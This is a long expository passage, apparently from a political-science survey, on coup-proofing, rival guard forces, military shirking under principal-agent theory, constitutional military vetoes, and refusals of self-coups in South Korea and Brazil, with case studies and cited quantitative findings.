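|---|---|---|
| Relatives and members of the ruler's tribe or sect in key posts | Alawite officers in Syria | Disposition of the officers in those posts |
| A rival armed force | The Saudi National Guard | Capability gap |
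| Several security agencies that watch the army and each other | Iraq after 1973 | Capability gap, because plotters find it harder to organise |
| Technical training for regular officers | Staff colleges in all three countries | Capability gap, possibly in both directions |
| Money | Oil revenue, or import licences in Syria | Disposition, and opportunity where it buys public support |

Rulers have too few relatives and members of their own community to fill all their forces with them. The Alawites, Asad's religious minority, made up about 12% of Syrians. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, but holding down a hostile population can take 20, as it did in Northern Ireland. The Alawites could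 just about have policed the country, but they couldn't also have filled an army. By the same arithmetic, a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply the 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers of a single division, and Saddam's own tribe, at about 0.1% of Iraqis, was too small for that. So both rulers still needed a large army of people they didn't fully trust.

Money could buy support outside the army as well as inside it. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, soldiers and civilians rose against Saddam in the south and the Kurds rose in the north, but Baghdad stayed quiet. Many of its middle-class residents owed their jobs to the government, which also controlled the food supply. At least two brigades of the Republican Guard, the main rival force to the regular army, were also in the city, so it's hard to say how much of the calm came from support and how much from fear.

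Quinlivan argued that training, one of the items in the list, makes officers more cautious about coups, even though it should also make them better at carrying one out. A skilled officer will assume that he has to defeat the guard force, work out that he needs several times its strength, and bring more units into the plot. Each extra conspirator might expose it. If every officer he approaches has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the risk of exposure is 14% with three officers, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

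This is plausible, but Quinlivan doesn't show that trained officers have dropped plots for this reason. Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, in *Pitfalls of Professionalism*, investigate whether military academies instead raise the risk of a coup. An academy lets future commanders of different units get to know and trust each other, and plotters badly need that trust.

The three countries also can't show how much coup-proofing achieved, because Quinlivan picked governments that had survived. Coups were becoming rarer in the leading Arab states anyway, and he acknowledged other reasons for this, such as military governments' failure to solve their countries' problems and the prestige officers had lost through military defeats. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, is more sceptical. It argues that coup-proofing ended the runs of successive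 coups and gave rulers more time, but that the general risk of a coup stayed high even for rulers who lasted many years.

### Rival armed forces

Counterbalancing means setting up an armed rival to the regular army, outside its chain of command. Quinlivan thought the rival could be much smaller than the army because it only has to stop disloyal units close enough to reach the palace, not win a civil war. But it needs the same kind of heavy weapons, or officers won't take it seriously, and it should answer to the ruler rather than the defence ministry. Its location matters too. In the 1970s the Saudi government stationed the regular army along the borders and invasion routes, and put National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital.

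Counterbalancing the army with a rival force might protect a government by making a coup harder to organise, since plotters would need help from people they rarely meet, or by giving some soldiers a reason to fight back. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) compared these explanations using 16 case studies and new data on countries' security forces. It found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist.

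This adds to Singh's account, in which officers follow the likely winner because they dread fighting each other. Guards often have more to lose from a coup than other soldiers do, because a new government may disband them. Suppose that Colonel B in the earlier two-colonel game commands the palace guard and that a successful coup would leave him with −1 instead of 2. Fighting Colonel A is still worth 0 to each of them, so B does better by staying loyal whatever A does. If A knows this, he stays loyal too, since joining the coup would mean a fight worth 0 and loyalty is worth 2. A broadcast claiming that the guard has joined the coup is unlikely to convince him. The plotters could still win B over by offering him a good enough place in the new government.

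Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, tested several kinds of coup-proofing on 151 states from the early 1960s to 2008. He estimated the chance of an attempt and the chance of success in one model, to allow for the fact that plotters choose when to act. He measured rival forces in three ways. None had a statistically significant effect on the number of attempts, but all three went with a lower chance of success:

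- Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in the share of armed personnel who belonged to paramilitary forces cut the chance of success by 31%.
- The same move on Belkin and Schofer's index, which combines the number and size of rival forces, cut it from 69% to 36%.
- A larger number of separate forces able to fight on the ground cut it from 77% to 22%.

The exact sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. Belkin and Schofer's index, for example, stops in 1986, and using it meant leaving out 49 countries and more than 71% of the observations.

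Other studies disagree about attempts. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, concludes that rival forces and military spending both deter coup activity. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) took up the subject in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* because a recent study had found that dividing the military reduced neither coup attempts nor their success. There is fairly good evidence that rival forces make coups fail, since De Bruin and Powell both found it, but weaker evidence that they deter plotters.

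One possible reason why guards that defeat coups don't seem to discourage them is that rulers create guards where coups are already likely. A guard could then deter half of all plots and still leave the country with an average number of attempts. The guard may also give officers a new grievance. De Bruin (2020) argues in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* that counterbalancing causes resentment in the regular army, which can provoke new attempts. Officers who overthrew Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966, for instance, resented the better treatment of his guard regiment.

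A guard may make a ruler safer even if it provokes more coup attempts. If it cuts each attempt's chance of success by 47%, roughly the effect Powell found with Belkin and Schofer's index, attempts would have to rise by almost 90% before the ruler was worse off. With a smaller rise, the capital might see more fighting, but the ruler would be more likely to stay in power.

### Pay and equipment

A ruler can try to make officers want a coup less, rather than make one harder to carry out. Powell found that a country at the 20th percentile of military spending per soldier had a 3.3% chance of a coup attempt each year, compared with 1.9% at the 80th percentile. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers cut the risk of an attempt by 31%.

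Powell found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where spending per soldier was higher, and that armoured vehicles made no significant difference. In the teaching model's terms, the money seems to have raised *w*, the value of obeying, without raising *p*, the chance of success.

His results also suggest that poor countries may have more coups partly because their governments can't afford to keep soldiers content. When he left out spending per soldier, the yearly risk of an attempt was 3.5% at the 20th percentile of income and 2.2% at the 80th. Once he included it, income no longer had a significant effect. However, rich countries tend to spend more on each soldier whatever their officers think of the government, so the effects of wealth and spending can be hard to separate statistically. Collier and Hoeffler found no effect of spending per soldier in their much smaller sample,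 and no characteristic of the armed forces passed Gassebner and colleagues' test.

Rulers' fear of a coup can also hide the effect of pay, a problem Collier and Hoeffler faced too. If half of all rulers face an 8% yearly risk and halve it by raising soldiers' pay, while the others face a 4% risk and do nothing, both groups end up at 4%. The pay rise then looks useless, even though it prevented half the coups in the first group. Powell's model accounted for the time since the last coup attempt, which should capture some of a ruler's fear, but probably not all of it.

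Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, looks like a case of a frightened ruler spending more on his army. Mobutu Sese Seko seized power there in 1965, and the next year the army's high command forced him to dismiss his prime minister. He came to fear a coup, and spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975, while the army grew from 25,000 to 55,000 soldiers. Mobutu also set up so many rival forces that by 1980 Zaire was in the top tenth of countries on two of Powell's measures of counterbalancing. Nobody openly attempted a coup against him, but we can't tell whether the spending or the rival forces prevented one.

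Who gets the money also matters. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied the Middle East and North Africa using data on public spending, officers' salaries and the rank of coup-makers. They found that counterbalancing and a larger share of spending on defence worked best to prevent coups by elite officers, while social spending did more to prevent coups by combat officers. Perhaps this is because junior officers live more like other citizens and benefit less from the defence budget. If so, a ruler who moves money from schools to the army may anger junior officers even if the generals are satisfied.

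### Purges and when rulers make them

Dismissing suspect officers should make an army less willing and less able to rebel, but officers who expect dismissal may strike first, as Idi Amin did. Powell measured purges by reductions in the number of soldiers and by ethnic groups' loss of political power, and neither measure reliably predicted fewer coups. The troop measure is crude because it also counts ordinary cuts, such as those in Europe after the Cold War.

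In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga (2013), who later published under the name Sudduth, argued that dictators purge when their rivals are temporarily too weak to carry out a coup. Koga reasoned that a purge can provoke an immediate coup, so a dictator does better to wait until then. This contradicted the usual view that rulers purge when they are most afraid of a coup.

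For example, suppose a ruler who does nothing has a 5% chance each year of losing power to a coup, which adds up to about 40% over ten years. A purge would provoke an immediate coup attempt but end the danger if he survived it. He would be safer leaving the officers alone if that attempt had a 60% chance of success, but safer purging them if it had a 20% chance. A purge may therefore be most dangerous for the rulers who face the strongest rivals.

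Koga argues that a dictator's rivals are weakest just after a coup, whether it succeeded or failed, because the coup changes what each rival expects the others to do. Koga tested this on 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003, using new data on military purges, and found strong support.

This seems to conflict with the coup trap. Powell estimates that a country that had an attempt last year has a 38% chance of another this year, compared with 17% after five years without one. The two findings could both be right, because there may be more attempts soon after a coup but fewer successful ones. Koga's theory concerns coups that remove the dictator, while Powell's figures include failures.

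Purges involve the commitment problem, since a ruler can't convincingly promise the remaining officers that he won't dismiss them next. Creating a guard force is similarly dangerous, because the regular army has a reason to strike before the guard is strong enough to do much to stop it. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) argues that timing is essential to how dictators manage to divide their armed forces despite this risk.

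Two of Quinlivan's cases suggest other ways to reduce the danger. The Saudi National Guard grew out of tribal forces that were older than the regular army, so it wasn't a new rival to the army. In Syria, Asad's Defence Companies began as units that protected airfields and important government buildings. Officers may have found that less alarming than a force openly created to prevent coups, though Quinlivan doesn't report what they thought.

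### Armies drawn from the ruler's own group

Rulers often fill key military posts with members of their own ethnic or religious group, a practice known as ethnic stacking. In Syria the practice ended a long series of coups, but it also helped cause some of them. The French colonial administration had recruited officers mainly from minorities, including Alawites, Druze, Ismailis and Kurds. After independence, factions from these groups plotted with and against each other. Kurdish officers lost their influence after a coup in 1954, and Sunni officers lost theirs after the Baath party's coup in 1963. Druze officers helped two Alawite generals seize power in another coup in 1966. When one of the Druze officers failed to get a powerful position in the new regime, Druze officers attempted their own coup and lost their influence when it failed. By 1970 Alawites held nearly all the principal positions.

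Kenya had similar trouble when President Daniel arap Moi set out to fill the armed forces with his own Kalenjin group. In 1982 members of the air force, which was still mainly Luo and Kikuyu, attempted a coup that failed after heavy bloodshed. Powell cites this attempt to show that removing a group from power can be dangerous, even if a ruler who survives it is safer afterwards. Kenya also had a strong rival force, the General Service Unit, about a quarter of the army's size. Ethnic stacking and rival forces often occur together, so it's hard to separate their effects.

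Excluded groups can also rebel from outside the army. The political scientist Philip Roessler argued in 2011 that African rulers who shut rival groups out of government lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk of civil war. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, found that in autocracies between 1971 and 2011, heavy coup-proofing went with more civil wars where the risk of a coup was high but made no difference where it was low. He suggests that a ruler who fears a coup is reluctant to send his most trusted troops away from the capital, which gives rebels elsewhere a better chance.

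### When the guard defects

The people a ruler relies on to stop a coup are well placed to carry one out. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the head of security for Iraq's ruling Baath party, attempted a coup. It was poorly organised and had little political support, but it almost succeeded, helped by his position as the regime's only security chief. The government then created several security agencies with overlapping tasks. Quinlivan compares this to a market with many sellers and one buyer, where competition for the ruler's favour gives agencies good reason to be loyal and active.

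Hafez al-Asad nearly lost power to his brother Rifaat, who commanded the Defence Companies. These had grown to four brigades and were the largest force in Damascus. When Hafez fell seriously ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. In February 1984 two other elite forces, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard, took up positions in the city, and part of an armoured division came to support them. Rifaat ordered his troops into the city on 30 March but backed down after the brothers met.

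Asad waited until the danger had passed before acting against his brother Rifaat, as Koga's theory predicts. In May he sent Rifaat to Moscow with a planeload of other senior officers, and Rifaat later went into exile in Geneva. Asad then shrank the Defence Companies and cut their soldiers' pay to the regular army's level. He survived because he had more than one guard force and their commanders didn't unite against him. In Niger and Gabon, by contrast, the commanders of the rulers' guards seized power.

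Saddam dealt with the problem by adding a second guard force. The Republican Guard was a single large brigade in 1980 and had 28 brigades by the end of the war with Iran. That was too many brigades to fill with people from his home region, so after the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard to protect him from the ordinary Guard as well as from the army.

A ruler can't keep adding guards indefinitely, and eventually he has to trust somebody. It helps if the people he trusts can't expect to survive his fall. Quinlivan noted that Iraq's security services had committed so many abuses that their members couldn't simply change sides. He cites a journalist's report that when Kurdish rebels captured a prison from 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. This fits Paine's argument that forces fight hardest for a ruler when they have no future under his successor. It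 also suggests that such a regime is vulnerable to offers of survival, which Quinlivan thought would erode its support more than threats of destruction would.

### The cost in fighting power

Coup-proofing can leave an army less able to win wars. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell, 2014) gives two reasons: rival forces take resources from the regular army, and dividing the military makes it harder to coordinate. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) also argues that coup-proofing harms battlefield performance.

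The 1973 war allows a comparison between Egypt and Syria, which fought Israel at the same time. Shortly before the war, each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the fighting in Sinai. Syria gave them to Asad's guard and two armoured divisions, not to the three infantry divisions that made the first assault. Quinlivan points out that those infantry divisions had surprise and a careful plan but lacked the best equipment. Syria's T-62s mostly fought later, in desperate attempts to break through. On the third day the guard lost many of its tanks in an attack by two battalions.

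The comparison is imperfect because the two armies were crossing very different ground. Syria's commanders also had an ordinary military reason to hold back their best divisions, which they hoped to send through any gap the infantry opened. The comparison shows how a ruler's safety can influence who gets the best weapons, but not how many battles Syria lost as a result.

Iraq shows that a ruler can relax some of these measures when losing a war becomes a greater danger than a coup. In March 1987 Saddam and his commanders reportedly discussed the risk that their defensive strategy would lead to defeat by Iran. They decided to expand the Republican Guard into a force that could attack. The Guard took in capable officers and college students from many backgrounds, and became central to Iraq's later offensives. This fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a ruler can safely allow a stronger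 army when the outside threat is larger. But coordination remained poor. Iraq's chief of staff during the 1990 invasion of Kuwait later said that the Guard had invaded without his knowledge.

Mobutu in Zaire, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Asad family in Syria had the most elaborate protection against coups, and none of them lost power to one. Rebels with foreign support drove out Mobutu in 1997, an American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and a rebel offensive overthrew Bashar al-Asad in December 2024. Coup-proofing may have made the armies of Zaire and Syria easier to defeat, but probably no Iraqi army could have stopped the 2003 invasion.

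## Disobedience short of a coup: shirking, refusal and the tutelary veto

An army can defy its government without trying to replace it. Feaver (2015), in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, points out that the United States has had no significant coup attempt since the Newburgh Conspiracy of 1783. Yet nearly every secretary of defence since 1989 has taken office believing that the balance between civilians and soldiers had gone wrong under their predecessor, and has tried to shift it back towards civilians. A list of coups does not record these disagreements over civilian control.

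The historian Richard Kohn treats civilian control as a matter of degree, but he also says in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* that it doesn't exist at all where the armed forces can use force or influence to dictate a particular policy. By that test, many governments that have never faced a coup have at times lost control of their armies.

### Working and shirking

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treated the relationship between the army and its civilian superiors as a principal-agent problem. In such a problem, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose interests differ and whose effort is hard to check.

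According to *Agency Theory*, an assessment of whether the model suits African countries, civilians want protection from enemies and want to keep the power to decide. Officers want policies that don't risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle, along with honour and as little interference as possible. In Feaver's terms, officers "work" when they do what civilians want as fully as they can and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences instead, so even a very busy army can be shirking.

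Some shirking is hard to tell from honest advice. Generals who dislike a proposed mission can exaggerate how many troops it would need. Other cases are clearer. According to *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (Wood, 2026), civilians told the US Air Force to plan bombing that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, but it planned strategic bombing of the Soviet Union, which it preferred. The heads of the services have also refused to show the secretary of defence the logs of their internal discussions.

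Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military. They can rely on journalists, think tanks and rival services to report problems, or they can order audits and hold hearings. At the extreme, they can take back decisions they had delegated. Closer monitoring takes more work, and officers resent it. Feaver's main contribution to the standard theory was to drop the assumption that a principal always punishes an agent caught shirking. A weak president, for example, may not dare to dismiss a popular general.

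A simplified version, which isn't in Feaver's own notation, shows why this matters. Let

- *g* be what an officer gains by doing things his own way,
- *d* the chance that civilians find out,
- *s* the chance that they punish him once they know,
- *F* the cost of the punishment to him, and
- *h* the value he places on obeying for its own sake.

He complies if *dsF* + *h* is at least *g*. The table uses invented numbers, with a gain of 10, a punishment of 50 and *h* at zero.

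| Civilians | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment if detected | Expected punishment | Officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, monitoring lightly | 30% | 60% | 9 | Shirks |
| Firm, monitoring closely | 50% | 60% | 15 | Complies |
| Hesitant, monitoring closely | 50% | 20% | 5 | Shirks |
| Hesitant, monitoring very closely | 90% | 20% | 9 | Shirks |

Closer monitoring prevents disobedience under the firm government but not under the hesitant one. Suppose the officer's disobedience lowers the government's payoff by 20, and moving from light to close monitoring lowers it by 8. The firm government should monitor closely, since it loses 8 to avoid losing 20. The hesitant one would lose the 8 and still be disobeyed, so it may as well stop monitoring unless it wants the information for another purpose. Few reports of shirking can therefore mean either that officers are obedient or that nobody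 is checking.

Honour can make up for weak punishment. If *h* is 5, the officer in the third row complies. Huntington had argued that professional ethics matter, and Feaver included them as one of several things that affect an officer's choice.

### How well the model fits the United States

Feaver used the model to explain why American officers mostly worked during the Cold War and shirked more in the 1990s. According to *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003), officers and civilians disagreed a good deal during the Cold War, but monitoring was fairly easy and officers expected punishment. They had learned to expect it in 1951, when President Truman dismissed General MacArthur, a war hero far more popular than Truman.

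In the 1990s officers disagreed more with civilian leaders and expected punishment less. A 1986 reform had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer. General Colin Powell, the chairman when Bill Clinton became president, was popular and politically skilled. Clinton had avoided service in Vietnam and was poorly placed to discipline him. Powell helped defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) see little doubt that insubordination occurred in two episodes, this one and MacArthur's. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell finished his term in 1993.

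The contrast fits Feaver's account, but the two generals did different things. MacArthur publicly opposed the government's strategy during a war. Powell opposed a change in personnel policy that many members of Congress also disliked, and advising on such policies was part of his job.

The evidence on monitoring is also not clear enough to support the model. Owens reports Feaver's view that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but then says that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. If monitoring was intrusive, weak punishment explains the shirking, but if there was so little oversight, weak monitoring would be enough to explain it. Swain, in *About Face*, also applies principal-agent theory to the United States and concludes that shirking is more likely under Republican presidents, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that relies on Clinton's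 weakness. If the theory can account for either pattern, the choice between them depends on how each scholar measures shirking and punishment, both of which are difficult to measure.

Failure can look like shirking too. Wood repeats the economist Gordon Tullock's example of a ten-level hierarchy in which each level carries out 90% of the orders it receives. Only about 35% of the leader's orders (0.9¹⁰) get through to the bottom, although nobody is especially disobedient. The American political scientist Jeff Donnithorne asks whether it is fair to accuse an agent of shirking for failing at an impossible task.

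Donnithorne also objects that the model doesn't separate advising on a policy from carrying it out, that it treats four services with different preferences as one agent, and that it covers whether officers comply when what matters is how they comply. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, Jim Golby, a US Army strategist, finds the first point most valuable because it shows that officers can bargain over how much freedom they will have later in exchange for accepting a policy now. He rejects the last point because senior officers do sometimes want to avoid a mission altogether, and civilians have reason to fear half-hearted compliance even from officers who accept their orders.

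Another complication is that American officers answer to both the president and Congress. Deborah Avant amended Feaver's model to allow for this, and most scholars since have expected officers to gain freedom when the two disagree. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found Air Force cases that contradict this expectation. In 2013 the Air Force wanted to retire its A-10 attack aircraft to save money, and President Obama agreed. Members of Congress with A-10 bases in their states opposed this, and Congress banned the retirement. The Air Force lost despite the president's support because Congress controlled the money. Disagreement between superiors probably helps officers only when the superior who agrees with them has the authority to decide.

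Feaver limited the model to countries where officers accept that civilians may punish them. Where they don't, trying to punish them can set off the coup it was meant to prevent. *Agency Theory* replies that civilian governments that have little power to coerce their officers can still punish them through regional organisations, for example by getting their army excluded from regional forces. That may deter some officers, but it doesn't help a minister who wants to cut a general's budget immediately. In many countries the army's power to punish the government matters more than this regional pressure.

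### Vetoes written into constitutions

Officers who hold that power can tell politicians in advance which decisions they won't accept, so they don't need to shirk. Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, distinguished two ways they do this after handing office back to civilians. Tutelary powers are broad, ill-defined oversight of the government, which officers often claim as "guarantors" of the constitution. Reserved domains are particular subjects, such as the military budget, that officers remove from elected politicians' control.

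Democracies also take some decisions away from elected politicians, as the United States does with interest rates. Valenzuela distinguishes such arrangements from reserved domains by how they arose. Accountable politicians negotiated the independence of central banks, whereas reserved domains come from people whom voters can't remove and who can threaten to end democracy.

His main example was Chile under the constitution that General Pinochet enacted in 1980. The commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police held four of the eight seats on a National Security Council that could examine any serious threat to the institutional system. Pinochet could remain head of the army for eight years after elected government returned in 1990, and he refused to resign when the new president, Patricio Aylwin, asked him to. The military budget could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms,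 and ministers had almost no say over promotions. The main right-wing alliance won about 33% of the vote for the Senate and 42% of the contested seats. Nine appointed senators then gave the right a majority, which it could use to block constitutional reform.

Valenzuela argued that such powers would not last without the threat of a coup. Chile's later history mostly supports him. The army staged shows of force in December 1990 and May 1993, when investigators were looking into payments to Pinochet's son. Pinochet gave up his command in 1998. By 2005 the threat of a coup had faded enough for Congress to abolish the appointed senators and let presidents dismiss commanders, and no coup followed.

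Turkey's generals lost their veto less gently. On 28 February 1997 the officers on the National Security Council gave Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist, a list of measures to defend secularism. He signed it, but resigned in June under continued pressure, and a civilian replaced him. Reforms linked to Turkey's bid to join the European Union then reduced the council to an advisory body. In April 2007 the general staff tried again, warning the government on its website about its choice of president. The government called an early election, won it easily and installed its candidate, Abdullah Gül. Because the government had ignored this threat and survived, any further threat would have been much less effective. Mass trials later imprisoned hundreds of officers, though courts overturned many of the convictions because of doubts about the evidence.

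In Thailand a coup created the veto. The junta that took power in 2014 introduced a constitution that, for five years, let 250 senators, nearly all chosen by the junta, vote with the 500 elected members of the House to choose a prime minister. A candidate needed 376 votes, which meant 126 elected members if every senator supported him, but just over three-quarters of the House if none did. In 2019 the senators helped to keep the coup's leader, Prayuth Chan-ocha, in office. In July 2023 Pita Limjaroenrat, whose party had won the most seats and whose coalition held more than 300, fell short because most senators refused to support him. The senators' power to choose a prime minister ended in 2024, but that August the Constitutional Court dissolved Pita's party, so elected politicians still faced a check that voters couldn't remove.

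Myanmar's army had the strongest veto of the four. The 2008 constitution gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three-quarters of the votes for important amendments, so nobody could pass them without the army's consent. Its commander-in-chief also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. In March 2020 the military members blocked proposals from Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy to reduce their share of seats. The army seized power eleven months later, even though its veto had worked as intended.

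A veto lets an army stop a law but not choose the president. Suu Kyi's party had won the November 2020 election by a landslide, and the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire in 2021. He may have wanted an office that the army's quarter of the seats couldn't secure for him. The army justified the coup by alleging electoral fraud but never produced convincing evidence of it.

Pakistan, by contrast, has given its military more power by law. The army had ruled directly after the coups of 1958, 1977 and 1999. In November 2025 parliament passed the 27th amendment to the constitution, which made the army chief head of all the armed forces as well. It also gave officers promoted to field marshal lifelong rank and lifelong immunity from prosecution. Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief, benefited from both changes. The government said the new post would modernise the command.

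Whether this was an agreement or an imposition in Valenzuela's sense depends on what members of parliament thought would happen if they refused, so the vote alone doesn't settle it. Putting the services under one commander also removes a possible obstacle to a coup, since rulers who fear their armies usually prefer several commanders who don't trust each other.

### When disobeying the president means obeying the law

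Feaver wrote that civilians "have the right to be wrong", and that foolish obedience serves a republic better than enlightened shirking. This rule works for bad policies, but it doesn't settle what officers should do if the civilian at the top is breaking the constitution. Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* argues that research on armies and governments has largely ignored this danger. Designers face the same question when they ask AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders.

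On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and a decree issued in the name of the army chief of staff, General Park An-su, banned all political activity. Troops went to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to end martial law by majority vote. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and by about one in the morning 190 of them had voted unanimously to end it. Yoon lifted martial law a few hours later.

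The most senior officers had mostly complied, and much of the resistance came from below. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he received a similar order and told the reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Many soldiers moved slowly, which in Feaver's terms was shirking. The Constitutional Court, which unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that the passive conduct of soldiers and police and the resistance of citizens had helped the Assembly vote in time. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

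In Brazil the decisive refusals came earlier and from more senior officers. In the weeks after he lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, President Jair Bolsonaro discussed with the heads of the armed forces a draft decree that would have kept Lula from taking office. The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, later testified that they had refused to take part. Baptista Junior said that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered his forces, but Garnier denied it. Bolsonaro never signed the decree. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the main government buildings in Brasília, hoping that the army would intervene. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro, Garnier and six others over the plot, and sentenced Bolsonaro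 to more than 27 years in prison.

Both presidents were attempting a self-coup, and both failed partly because officers withheld their help. The officers' motives are harder to establish. Those who testify after a failed plot have good reason to say they acted on principle when they were only being cautious, since they may otherwise go to prison. Singh's coordination game offers another explanation, which is that even an officer who cared nothing for the constitution might have refused because he expected the president to lose. Korean soldiers could see on television that the Assembly was meeting and that crowds were gathering, and Brazilian generals knew that foreign governments had recognised Lula's victory.

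The law probably mattered even so, because officers could use it to judge what other officers were likely to do. In South Korea, the army's two civilian superiors gave it opposite instructions, but the constitution gave the Assembly the final say. Once the Assembly had voted, anyone still obeying Yoon knew that others might not. Brazil's law was less clear. Article 142 of its 1988 constitution says that the armed forces "guarantee constitutional powers", a phrase that Valenzuela had listed in 1990 as a possible source of tutelary power. Bolsonaro's supporters read it as permission for the army to settle disputes between the branches of government. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in April 2024, more than a year after the attack on Brasília.

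Refusal can become a veto when soldiers go beyond declining an order, such as one to clear a parliament, and claim a general right to judge what the constitution requires. They then take for themselves a decision that a simple refusal would have left to the parliament. Officers can also disguise a veto as a refusal, as in Guatemala in 1954, when they refused to arm a militia and then demanded the president's resignation.

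### Whether a veto replaces a coup or prepares one

Cases support both answers. A veto can make a coup unnecessary by giving officers most of what they would otherwise have to seize. When an army is stronger than the ruler it bargains with, a veto gives it more reason to obey. Turkey's generals got rid of Erbakan in 1997 without having to govern, and Chile's had little reason to overthrow governments that couldn't cut their budget.

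But a veto also preserves the means of carrying out a coup. If ministers can't influence promotions or see what military intelligence is doing, they can't remove ambitious officers or discover their plans. Myanmar is the clearest example. Its constitution reserved one vice-presidency for a nominee of the military members of parliament, who had chosen Myint Swe, a former general. When soldiers arrested the president on 1 February 2021, Myint Swe took over as acting president and transferred power to Min Aung Hlaing, which gave the army's coup a legal form.

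The timing of coup attempts could help show whether a military veto replaces coups or prepares the way for them. If it replaces them, attempts should cluster when a government is about to take the veto away, because officers may soon be too weak to keep it. Attempts made while the veto is secure, by plotters using the posts and agencies it protects, would suggest that it prepares the way for coups. Simply comparing countries with and without vetoes is less informative, because armies often acquire a veto through an earlier coup, as in Thailand, and these countries would have a higher risk of another coup whatever the veto did.

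On this test, Myanmar supports the preparation view and Chile counts against it. Turkey's 2016 coup attempt came after the generals had lost their veto, but most of the high command opposed the attempt, so it can't show what the generals who had held the veto would have done. Four or five countries are also too few for a firm answer. A better study would record for each year which powers an army held, whether the government challenged those powers and how the officers responded. The Turkish government's defiance of the army in 2007 would be one of the most useful entries, even though nobody attempted a coup that year.

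## Whether foreign military training makes coups more or less likely

The United States hopes to teach foreign officers the kind of restraint that Brazilian commanders showed when they refused to help Bolsonaro. But the programmes that teach officers to respect civilian rule also teach them to plan operations and lead troops. Of the factors studied in research on coups, training is the most like a medical treatment, because governments decide who gets it and researchers can compare those who did with those who didn't.

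### The main American programme

Researchers have paid most attention to International Military Education and Training (IMET), through which the United States pays for foreign soldiers, mostly junior and senior officers, to take American courses. Some courses last a few weeks and are held in the students' own country, while others last a year and are held in the United States. Subjects include English, intelligence work, infantry tactics and, at the war colleges, national strategy. The curriculum also explicitly includes human rights and civil-military relations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Reforming the U.S. International Military Education and Training Program* notes that the students often include future colonels and generals, and that many policymakers value the programme for the personal ties it creates.

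Since 1999 the State and Defense Departments have published yearly reports on whom they train. Security Force Monitor's *Unlocking the Department of State's foreign military training data* (2019) turned more than 5,600 pages of these reports into a searchable database, which had 255,007 entries by the group's 2024 update, *Detailed sourcing for our database of 255,007 U.S. foreign military trainings*. Each entry gives the country, the programme, the course, the number of students, the cost and sometimes the students' unit. It doesn't name the students, so nobody can use the database to check which of them later joined a coup.

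### Values against capability

In the teaching model, a course that persuades officers that civilians should govern raises *L*, how strongly they object to ruling unlawfully. A course can also raise *p*, their chance of success, by making them better at planning and leading. Training may raise *w*, the value of obeying, because the US government must by law cut off IMET when soldiers overthrow an elected government. With the numbers used earlier, a course that raised *p* from 50% to 55% would have to add at least 8 to *L* and *w* together to keep the army from becoming more dangerous.

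Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, expect training to have a larger effect on capability than on norms. They doubt that a fairly short stay in the United States can outweigh the habits and incentives of an officer's own army. The lessons can also conflict. An officer who has learned to respect both human rights and civilian authority has no clear instruction when the civilian authority abuses people. Joyce (2021), in *Mixed Messages*, argues that liberal powers don't acknowledge the dilemma they face in spreading such norms. Savage and Caverley think officers are most likely to retain the lesson that soldiers belong to a profession separate from their government. Finer had regarded this view as a reason officers intervene.

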